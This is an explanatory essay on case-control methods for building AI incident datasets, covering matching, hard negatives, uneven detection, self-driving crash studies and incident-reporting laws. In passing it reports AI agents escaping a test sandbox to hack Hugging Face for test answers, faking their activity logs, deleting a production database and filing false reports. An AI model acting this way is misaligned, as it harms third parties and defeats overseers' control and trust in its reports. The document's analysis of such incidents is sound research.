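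Recording cases and controls with unequal accuracy can create an association that doesn't exist. Suppose write access made no difference, so that 200 of 1,000 cases and 200 of 1,000 controls had it. If news reports failed to mention it for 50 of those cases and the builder recorded them as not having it, the odds ratio would be 0.7, and write access would seem to protect users. Equal errors in both groups would leave the odds ratio at 1. But when a real association exists, equal errors don't always reduce the bias. In a hypothetical example from Wacholder and colleagues with a true odds ratio of 6, errors in the cases alone lower the estimate to 3.2, and errors in both groups lower it to 2.7.

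### When a classifier learns the source

A text classifier is more exposed to this problem than a regression on a few chosen features, because it can use anything in the record, including writing style. If the incidents are news stories and the controls are chat logs, the classifier can separate them almost perfectly by words such as "reportedly" and "spokesperson". Prior correction can't help, because all the text that reads like news is labeled as a case and all the text that reads like chat as a control, which no single constant can correct. In use, the classifier would see only chats and would probably flag almost none of them.

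Guardrail developers mostly avoid news stories, but they often take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections. *SafeThinker* (2026) trained its classifier on 4,950 harmful prompts from one dataset and 6,000 harmless ones from two others. It used nearly equal numbers to prevent bias towards one class, but the dataset a prompt came from still determines its label.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much such classifiers gain from recognising the source. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign. His classifiers were simple and used a language model's internal activations as input. One had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Its AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. A separate classifier correctly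 identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

Some of this drop may be unrelated to source, because an unseen dataset can also contain new kinds of attack. A gap of 12.5 percentage points remained in datasets that contained both classes, so including both labels in each dataset doesn't fully solve the problem. Reweighting the records and balancing the classes didn't close the gap either. A builder could use a language model to rewrite the news stories as chat logs, but the controls would need rewriting too, or the classifier could learn to tell the classes apart by signs of the rewriting.

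Researchers can also build a control from a news story alone. Wang and colleagues reconstruct reported incidents offline and pair each with a control that lacks only the alleged cause. One reconstruction is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database. The agent runs software tests that use the production database in the reconstruction and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the reconstruction sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the reconstructions, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

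The rate in the controls is low mostly by design, since Wang and colleagues checked beforehand that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm there. The 18% to 33% rate is more informative because it shows how often current models cause the harm in the rebuilt incidents. However, they rebuilt those situations because they had ended badly, and the experiment can't be used to estimate how often users encounter them.

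### Matching, step by step

Builders with access to logs can deal with confounders by matching. Suppose that 250,000 of the million sessions are programming work. Of these, 150,000 have write access and 0.36% of them cause harm, compared with 0.12% of the 100,000 without it. Of the other 750,000 sessions, 50,000 have write access and 0.12% of them cause harm, compared with 0.04% of the 700,000 without it. The totals are still 600 harms with write access and 400 without, but within each kind of work, write access only triples the risk. The rest of the sixfold difference arises because programming is riskier and programmers grant write access more often. The sixfold figure is still correct for predicting harm from write access alone, but a developer who wants to know how much removing write access would reduce harm needs the threefold figure, assuming there are no other confounders.

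To match, the builder takes each harmful session, notes the kind of work, and draws a random harmless session of the same kind. The 1,000 pairs would come out roughly like this:

| | Control had write access | Control had no write access |
|---|---|---|
| Case had write access | 328 | 272 |
| Case had no write access | 91 | 309 |

The estimate uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two sessions had different settings. In the other 637 pairs, both sessions had the same setting, so they provide no information about its effect. The medical reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains that the odds ratio is the ratio between the two kinds of discordant pair, which here is 272 / 91, or 3.0.

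Conditional logistic regression extends this to many features and to several controls per case. It gives each matched set its own intercept, α, so that the odds of harm in a session with features x are exp(α + βx). Given that exactly one session of a pair was harmful, the probability that it was the one that really was harmful is

exp(βx_case) / [exp(βx_case) + exp(βx_control)]

Each further control adds a term to the denominator. The intercept has disappeared because exp(α) multiplied every term, top and bottom. The conditional likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the sets, and the estimate is the β that makes it largest. In the example, a pair with equal settings contributes ½ whatever β is, so the part that matters is

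[e^β / (1 + e^β)]^272 × [1 / (1 + e^β)]^91

This is largest when e^β, the odds ratio, equals 272 / 91.

Among the 2,000 sessions, 60% of the cases and 42% of the controls have write access, so ignoring the matching and treating them as an ordinary case-control sample gives an odds ratio of only 2.1 instead of 3. Matching made the controls resemble the cases, so they no longer represent all harmless sessions. *Thrombosis after Travel* describes the same bias in a study that used patients' partners as controls, which made the two groups similar because couples tend to travel together. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for every pair errs in the other direction. It gives an odds ratio of about 9, the square of the right answer, because each intercept is estimated from only two records. Here the builder matched only on the kind of work, so an ordinary regression with one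 intercept for programming and another for everything else would also give 3.

Builders could get the same result by drawing random controls and adjusting for the kind of work afterwards. In *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options*, Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992) say that matching usually improves precision only a little unless the confounder is strong. They consider it more useful when the confounder is hard to measure, such as the differences between neighbourhoods. The AI equivalent might be matching on the customer's company, as a proxy for its backup policy, staff skill and much else that the logs don't record.

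### The same moment, or the same user

AI products change quickly, so controls should also come from the same period as the cases. Suppose the 1,000 cases date from before the agent became popular with programmers, and the controls from afterwards, when half of all sessions have write access. The odds ratio then falls from 6 to 1.5, even though the risk from write access hasn't changed.

In a nested case-control study, the researcher draws controls for each case from the members of a cohort who were still at risk when that case occurred. For an agent, time could be measured by the number of commands it has run. If an agent deletes a database at its fortieth command, its controls are sessions that reached the fortieth command without causing harm. This keeps long sessions from looking dangerous merely because they offer more opportunities for harm. A session that causes harm at its ninetieth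 command can be a control for this case, because it had caused none by its fortieth. Wacholder and colleagues warn against excluding such future cases, since they were part of the study base until the harm occurred.

A related design draws controls from all sessions, whether or not they caused harm. The odds ratio then equals the risk ratio, even if the harm is common. The choice of design makes little difference in the running example, but it matters for data from people who deliberately attack a model. If 60% of attacks with some feature succeed and 10% of attacks without it do, the risk ratio is 6 and the ordinary odds ratio is 13.5.

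A user's closest match is the same user at another time. In 1991 the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure proposed the case-crossover design, which compares the period just before a harm with an earlier period for the same person. Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used it in 1997 to study 699 drivers who owned mobile phones and had been in a collision. They compared each driver's calls just before the crash with those at a similar time on an earlier day, and estimated that phone use roughly quadrupled the risk of a collision. Because each driver was compared with themselves, a lasting trait such as recklessness could not explain the result.

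To apply this to an agent, the builder pairs each harmful session with an earlier session by the same user or deployment, then analyses the discordant pairs as before. Deployments that always grant write access drop out, however many harms occur in them. The design also assumes that the feature has no time trend. Suppose write access were harmless, but users tended to grant it at some point and never withdraw it. The harmful session is always the later one, so in every discordant pair it would be the one with write access, and the estimated odds ratio would be infinite. Adding control sessions from after the harm might not fix this, because someone who has just lost a database may well revoke the agent's access.

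### What matching can destroy

Overmatching is matching that does more harm than good, for example by removing the effect under study. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of oestrogen, which can thicken the womb's lining, which in turn can lead to cancer. Comparing only women who have this thickening hides much of oestrogen's effect. Someone building an incident dataset to study the effect of write access would make the same mistake by matching sessions on whether the agent issued a delete command, because write access does much of its damage by making such commands possible.

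Another form leaves the estimate unbiased but wastes data. If the builder matched on something that nearly determines write access, such as the version of the permissions screen, both members of perhaps 95% of pairs would have the same setting. The remaining 50 pairs would give a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.6 to 5.7, compared with 2.4 to 3.8 from the 363 discordant pairs in the example.

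Matching also hides the effect of the matched variable itself. Programming sessions are almost six times as likely to cause harm as other sessions, but the matched sample contains 660 programming cases and 660 programming controls, so the association has vanished. Absolute risks disappear with it, because the sampling fraction now differs between the two kinds of work. The builder drew about 1 in 378 of the harmless programming sessions and 1 in 2,205 of the others. The intercept shift therefore needs a separate constant for each kind of work. Subtracting ln 999 everywhere, as for an unmatched sample, gives badly wrong answers:

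| Kind of session | True risk | Cases | Matched controls | Risk with one constant | Risk with two constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, write access | 0.36% | 540 | 396 | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| Programming, no write access | 0.12% | 120 | 264 | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Other, write access | 0.12% | 60 | 23 | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Other, no write access | 0.04% | 280 | 317 | 0.09% | 0.04% |

With one constant, the riskiest group wrongly drops to second place. The remedy is easy if the builder plans for it. Wacholder and colleagues note that a researcher who keeps the matching variable for everyone eligible, including those not chosen, can recover its effect. An AI developer would need to save a count of all sessions of each kind before discarding those it didn't select.

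### Hard negatives

Machine-learning practitioners often use hard negatives as controls. These are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Epidemiologists would not call these controls representative, but a random harmless session might be a request for a recipe, which teaches a classifier little. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, agree that controls similar to the cases are often more useful, and they show how to use them without distorting the estimated risks.

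Their method starts with a rough model, the pilot, which gives each session a preliminary risk p̃(x). With y = 1 for a harmful session and y = 0 for a harmless one, the builder keeps each session with probability |y − p̃(x)|. A harmless session that the pilot considers risky therefore has a better chance of selection than one that looks safe. The builder then fits a second model to the sample. Selection has shifted each session's log-odds by minus the pilot's own log-odds, so the correction adds them back:

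true log-odds = log-odds in the sample + pilot's log-odds

In the running example, suppose the pilot underestimates the effect of write access and estimates the risk at 0.15% with it and 0.05% without it. The sample keeps nearly all the cases, plus about 300 harmless sessions with write access and 400 without it. The odds of harm in the sample are therefore 2 with write access and 1 without. Multiplying these by the pilot's odds of about 0.0015 and 0.0005 gives the true values, 0.003 and 0.0005. Without this correction, the odds ratio would be 2 instead of 6, and the hard negatives would lead the model to underestimate the effect of write access.

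Local case-control sampling also helps when the model is misspecified. Fithian and Hastie give a hypothetical example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic regression that ignores this interaction gives oatmeal an odds ratio of about 4.0 when fitted to the whole population, but 0.44 when fitted to a balanced case-control sample. Oatmeal then appears protective instead of harmful, and adjusting the intercept doesn't fix this. The estimate from local case-control sampling converges to the whole-population estimate as long as the pilot model's estimate does. Fithian and Hastie suggest using the previous day's model as the pilot if a team retrains daily, and a weighted case-control fit otherwise.

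If the model's form is right and the pilot is good, the estimates have exactly twice the variance of a fit to all the data, however few records remain. Fithian and Hastie tested this on a collection of web pages, most of them spam. They kept about a tenth of the pages and got variances a little more than twice those of the full fit, while ordinary case-control sampling did considerably worse with twice as many pages.

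Most hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble incidents) don't have a known probability of selection. An engineer who writes harmless prompts that look like attacks isn't sampling from any population, so there is no sampling rate to correct for. Builders can still train on such prompts, but they would then need a random sample of real sessions to calibrate the model's probabilities. Some of the sessions labeled harmless that most resemble incidents may also contain harms that nobody noticed.

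### Comparing crashes with crashes

A study of self-driving cars shows how results can be misread when the controls have also suffered the harm. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) collected 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation and 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. Nearly half of the 2,100 involved driver-assistance systems that leave a human in charge. For the matched analysis, they used 548 California crashes of vehicles with more advanced automation, and compared each with five crashes of human-driven vehicles on similar roads nearby, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. They reported odds ratios of 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.98 for turning. Science Media Centre Spain told journalists in *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) that automated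 vehicles "suffer more accidents" in these situations.

The design cannot establish that. Its "cases" are crashes of automated cars and its "controls" are crashes of human-driven ones, so it contains no uneventful trips. It estimates whether a crash at dusk is more likely than a crash at another time to involve an automated car. The number of crashes is the crash rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven, which means that the odds ratio is the product of two quantities:

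(automated rate at dusk / automated rate otherwise) ÷ (human rate at dusk / human rate otherwise)

(automated miles at dusk / automated miles otherwise) ÷ (human miles at dusk / human miles otherwise)

Even if light didn't affect either group's crash rate, automated cars could have an odds ratio of 5.25 because they did a larger share of their driving at dusk than humans did. And if both groups drove at the same times of day, the ratio still wouldn't show which cars are safer. Suppose humans have 4 crashes per million miles at dusk and 2 at other times, while automated cars have 2.1 and 0.2. The odds ratio is 5.25, yet automated cars crash about half as often as humans at dusk and a tenth as often at other times.

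The matching creates a further difficulty. In the full data, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human ones, an odds ratio of about 0.7. The matched estimate is 5.25 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 10.8). The two figures come from different sets of vehicles, but the change still needs an explanation. Time of day largely determines whether it is dusk, so matching on it probably left few sets in which the light differed, and those differences may come mainly from the season or from how someone filled in the form. Abdel-Aty and Ding say they aimed to compare the characteristics of crashes, not crashes with non-crashes, but they also write that automated cars' accidents "generally have a lower chance of occurring".

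Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, asks whether the mix of crash types differs once a crash has happened, a narrower question that such data can answer. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. Jang compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, which companies had to report to the US road safety regulator, with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The main comparisons used only the automated-vehicle crashes with no human driver on board.

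The two sources have very different reporting thresholds, because companies must report minor bumps that nobody would mention to the police. Jang therefore filtered the company reports in two ways, first keeping only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and then, separately, keeping only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Jang accepted a difference between automated and human crashes only if it appeared under both filters. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% as large.

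Jang points out that the first result isn't directly comparable with Abdel-Aty and Ding's finding on turns, which it seems to contradict. The two cover different vehicles and turning manoeuvres and treat reporting differently. A type of crash can also make up a small share of all crashes without having a low rate. If other drivers ran into the back of automated cars more often, every other type of crash would make up a smaller share even if its rate stayed the same.

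Towing, a seemingly objective threshold for severity, also proved unequal, because fleet operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself even when the damage is slight. The company reports recorded a tow of only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, and a tow of the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human-driven ones, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

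To get closer to risk, Jang used struck vehicles to estimate the amount of use, a method traffic researchers call quasi-induced exposure. If drivers who run into the car ahead hit whichever car happens to be there, the struck cars are roughly a random sample of traffic. They can then serve as controls, like hospital patients with an unrelated disease. Automated cars struck another vehicle from behind about 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers is 1.

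The method fails if the way automated cars brake makes other vehicles hit them more often. If abrupt braking doubled the number of times they were struck, the correct ratio would be 0.24. Jang found no sign of this, because automated cars were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65%. This doesn't rule out the problem, since more of the automated cars may have been hit while still braking.

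Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, assigned the crash types from the companies' written accounts. Jang had instructed it to decide which vehicle struck the other from the points of contact alone, ignoring fault. The form's separate field for the damaged area showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Relying on the model would have cut the automated cars' share of striking from 10.7% to 4.1%, so Jang used the damage field for the ratio of 0.12. The companies also left facts out of their accounts that they had entered elsewhere on the form. Of the 512 crashes for which they named a police agency on the form, the model classed 237 as not worth reporting to the police, and the written accounts of those 237 never mentioned the police.

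## Which AI harms get detected and recorded?

A harm's detection probability is the chance that it reaches the dataset once it has occurred. Well-chosen controls don't raise this probability, and they usually don't make it equal for different kinds of harm.

Mengesha and colleagues divide the path from harm to database entry into six stages. People must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, and make a record that survives. Someone must then disclose it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. In one of their examples, an American chatbot gives a shocking reply, the reply spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement. That incident would probably pass every stage. In another, a credit-scoring model in a country where people don't speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes. That harm would probably go unrecorded because it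 is thinly spread, nobody affected can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and another system eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

Small differences at each stage compound. If a kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of six stages, 26% of such harms enter the dataset. If the chance is 50%, 1.6% do.

### Where harms drop out

Developers can take months to detect a harm even when their own model caused it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

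Harm in private conversations is even harder to detect. Extrapolating from figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, the matching entries in the OECD's monitor described only four harms for that year. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the monitor captured only about one such conversation in 100,000. All four harms involved suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, so whether a bad reply was recorded depended heavily on what the user did afterwards.

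The next stage, attribution, can lag behind detection. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI identified the culprits as its own agents. They had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI identified the agents. During those five days, an editor could have recorded an AI incident but not whose model caused it.

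Records can also be incomplete or false. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local.

Companies seldom report their own AI incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings warned in general terms about the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and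 the second kind of harm rarely costs them anything. The 67% isn't a detection probability, because naming a type of risk is much easier than reporting an incident, but the gap between the two figures suggests which harms a company has reason to mention.

Most records depend on press coverage and on who reads it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each to the AI Incident Database, while most contributors had submitted one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, although some run keyword searches or use machine translation to find stories in other languages. A harm reported only in a local newspaper in Albanian or Tamil won't enter the database unless a contributor comes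 across the story.

Although most harms never enter incident datasets, a famous one can enter more than once. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count a story that returns to the news weeks later as a new incident.

The press's preference for sudden harms also distorts comparisons between types of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children. It assigned 316 to sexualisation and 79 to addiction or compulsive use, but warns against concluding that sexualisation is the greater problem. Dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces a reportable event.

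At the last stage, a database excludes even well-documented events that don't meet its definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database's guide gives the example of a robot that detects its own fault and shuts itself down.

### What uneven detection does to the odds ratio

Let d₁ be the detection probability for harms with some feature and d₀ the probability for harms without it. If a harms occur with the feature and b without it, the dataset will contain about a × d₁ and b × d₀ of them. Random controls are unaffected, so the odds ratio changes only through the cases:

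observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (d₁ / d₀)

In the running example, suppose the dataset captures half of the harms with write access and a tenth of those without it.

| | Harmful sessions | Detection probability | Cases in dataset | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | 600 | 50% | 300 | 200 |
| No write access | 400 | 10% | 40 | 800 |

The odds are now 300 to 200 (1.5) with write access and 40 to 800 (0.05) without it. The odds ratio is 30, five times its true value of 6. The 660 missing harms are still among the million sessions and are counted as harmless, but a random draw of 1,000 controls would include fewer than one of them on average.

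The two probabilities affect the odds ratio only through the ratio between them. If they were 5% and 1%, the dataset would contain only 34 cases, but the odds ratio would again be 30. If both were 10%, it would be about 6, apart from random error. A dataset that misses nine harms in ten can therefore still give the right odds ratio, as long as it misses the same share with and without write access. If the probabilities were 10% with write access and 50% without it, the odds ratio would fall to 1.2, hiding nearly the whole effect. The ratio between the probabilities also compounds over the six stages. If harms with write access were only 1.3 times as likely as the others to pass each stage, they would be almost five times as likely to enter the dataset.

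Prior correction with the true base rate of 0.1% would give a risk of 0.44% with write access and 0.015% without it, when the true risks are 0.3% and 0.05%. The average would be right, but the model would assign too much of the harm to sessions with write access. If the developer mistook the 340 recorded harms for all the harms, the corrected risks would be 0.15% and 0.005%, both too low. In either case, a team that used this model to choose which sessions to review would pay too little attention to agents without write access, whose harms people already tend to overlook.

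The more harms are missing, the more wrong the odds ratio can be. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. If AI harms were reported at that rate, 90 of the 1,000 in the example would be missing. The odds ratio would be 5.1 if all 90 involved write access and 7.7 if none did, so it could not be far from 6. With 660 missing, the odds ratio could in principle be anything from zero to infinity, depending on which harms were detected.

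Detection can bias the result even when the feature doesn't affect detection. Suppose language doesn't affect the risk of harm, but two thirds of sessions with write access are in English, compared with a quarter of those without it. If the dataset captures half of the harms in English and 5% of those in other languages, it will contain 210 cases with write access and 65 without it. The odds ratio is then almost 13. It is still 6 among English sessions and among non-English sessions, because within each group harms are equally likely to be captured with or without write access. Country, industry or the company's fame could have the same effect.

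### Self-driving cars in the news and in official reports

Researchers can rarely compare an AI incident dataset with a fuller record of the same harms, but they can for self-driving cars in California. Companies that test these cars on public roads there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

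They say the two sources overlap for 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, and the department recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Late reporting doesn't seem to be the main reason for the weak correlation, because allowing the database a two-month delay raised it only to 0.199, and no delay of up to six months made it statistically significant.

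Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's κ measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the agreement achieves:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give.

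These results are good evidence against using monthly counts from the AI Incident Database as a substitute for collision counts. They are weaker evidence about detection, because the database has so few incidents. It had none in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The department had collisions in every month, so the two sources could not agree in any of those 46. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

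Small numbers would also weaken the correlation, even if every collision were equally likely to be recorded. Suppose there were 10 collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each had a 6% chance of entering the database. The expected correlation would be about 0.37. The observed correlation is 0.123, and its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, slightly below the value expected in this invented case.

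The sources also differ in scope. The 75 incidents include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, neither of which belongs in the state's reports on autonomous testing. The state also requires reports of minor bumps that newspapers would be unlikely to cover. The database could therefore include every serious collision in California and still correlate poorly with the state's total. Estimating d₁ and d₀ would require looking up each official collision in the database and comparing the share found for different kinds of crash.

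Abraham and colleagues argue that people can learn more by reading the incident reports than from the statistics. From the reports, they identified two turning points: when the robotaxi company Cruise arrived on California's roads in 2022 and when it withdrew in 2023. They deliberately ignored the companies' own safety reports. But they already knew the industry's history, so this wasn't a blind test, and readers might do worse with a less familiar kind of AI.

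### How an event came to light

Some datasets combine harms with dangers that researchers found before anyone suffered. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events involving AI agents and noted how each became public. The routes differ enormously in how often they lead to realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence:

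| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In responsible disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness so that the vendor can fix it, ideally before anyone exploits it. Few of these records involve realised harm, which is to be expected even if the weaknesses were serious. The overall share of records that involve realised harm, 38%, mostly reflects how many records of each type Kumar and colleagues found.

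The same mixture explains a striking pattern in the registry. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. It would be easy to conclude that autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely. But the share of records that come from attacks and failures in use, rather than from researchers' reports, rises almost identically:

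| Level of autonomy | Records | In the wild or safety failure | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needs approval for key actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

Researchers have published many weaknesses in assistants, and these harmless records lower the share of assistant records with realised harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations against fully autonomous systems, the share for those systems would fall from 54% to 20%, even if the systems caused harm just as often. Removing the 75 records from a single security research site, none of which involved realised harm, raises the overall share from 24% to 31%.

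Kumar and colleagues also recalculated each level's share as if all four levels had the full registry's mix of routes. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the steady rise disappeared. These figures are unreliable because some of them rest on one or two records, and they don't show that autonomy is safe. All these percentages are shares of published events, and the registry has no count of uses, so no one can calculate a risk from it.

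The registry has its own language bias. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events outside English-speaking countries. They didn't record the language or country of each event, so nobody can use the registry to measure how large the bias is.

### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could make detection more even, but so far it covers few harms. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 similarly requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The authorities also have no duty to combine or publish the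 reports.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful "frontier" models. According to the legal site LexBlog, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define such incidents the same way.

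Arnold and Llerena explain that this definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

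About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, but at a hearing on 10 August a state official said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three categories of reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena find the fourth arguable. The test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an escape, but it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and harder still to show that the breach materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A company would have to investigate before it knew whether it had to report, although one purpose of reporting is to prompt an investigation.

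The public learned of the breach because Hugging Face noticed it and both companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach could therefore appear in a news-based dataset and a European regulator's files but not among California's mandatory reports. Other victims may be less able to detect an attack or less inclined to publicise it. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed.

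The US federal government has since asked for more disclosure. In October 2026, after Anthropic revealed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer notes that the accompanying guidance from three federal agencies is voluntary. The guidance covers near misses, as well as cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach seems to be one of those cases.

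These thresholds determine what a dataset of official reports could show. Suppose a law covered only very large losses, and 10% of the harms involving write access were that large, compared with 1% of the others. The dataset would contain 60 cases with write access and 4 without it, giving an odds ratio of 60. That ratio would be correct for very large losses but ten times too high for harm in general. A developer who trained a model on this dataset would need to describe its predictions as risks of very large loss, not of harm in general.

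Limits on who must report bias the data more severely. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it can miss dangerous agents built on cheaper models that anyone can download. If only frontier developers report, harms from all other models have no chance of being recorded, and only frontier models will appear to cause harm. They add that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

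Even full compliance with reporting rules wouldn't necessarily add cases to the datasets that researchers use. California exempts critical-incident reports from public-records requests, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act go to the authorities, not the public. Regulators may therefore have a more even sample of incidents than most people who build safety models, who would still rely on news reports.

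## Can uneven detection be corrected?

Correcting for uneven detection requires information about detection, which the base rate does not provide. In the running example, suppose a model is trained on the 340 recorded cases, 300 with write access and 40 without, plus 340 random controls. After prior correction with the exact base rate of 0.1%, its predicted risks add up to about 1,000 harms over the million sessions. This matches the true total, so a developer who compared only the totals would find no error. But the model assigns about 880 of those harms to sessions with write access and 120 to the rest, when the true numbers are 600 and 400.

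The dataset captures half of the harms in sessions with write access and a tenth in the others, so no single constant can correct both groups. Prior correction divides all the sample odds by 999, but the right divisors are about 1,470 for sessions with write access and 294 for the others. The ratio of these divisors, 5, equals the ratio of the two detection probabilities, which can't be estimated from the cases and controls.

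### The dispute over oestrogen

Epidemiologists argued over a similar problem in the late 1970s. Several case-control studies had found that cancer of the endometrium, the lining of the womb, was much more common in women who took oestrogen after the menopause. In 1978 Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein proposed that detection might explain the association. Oestrogen can cause vaginal bleeding, and women who bleed tend to see a doctor, who may then find a small cancer that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Horwitz and Feinstein therefore chose controls who had undergone the same diagnostic procedures as the cases, such as dilatation and curettage, in which a doctor scrapes tissue from the womb. With these controls, the odds ratio in their data fell from about 12 to under 2.

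Critics replied that the new controls introduced another bias. If oestrogen makes women bleed, and bleeding leads to a D&C, women who had a D&C but no cancer will include too many oestrogen users. This would lower the odds ratio even if oestrogen did cause cancer.

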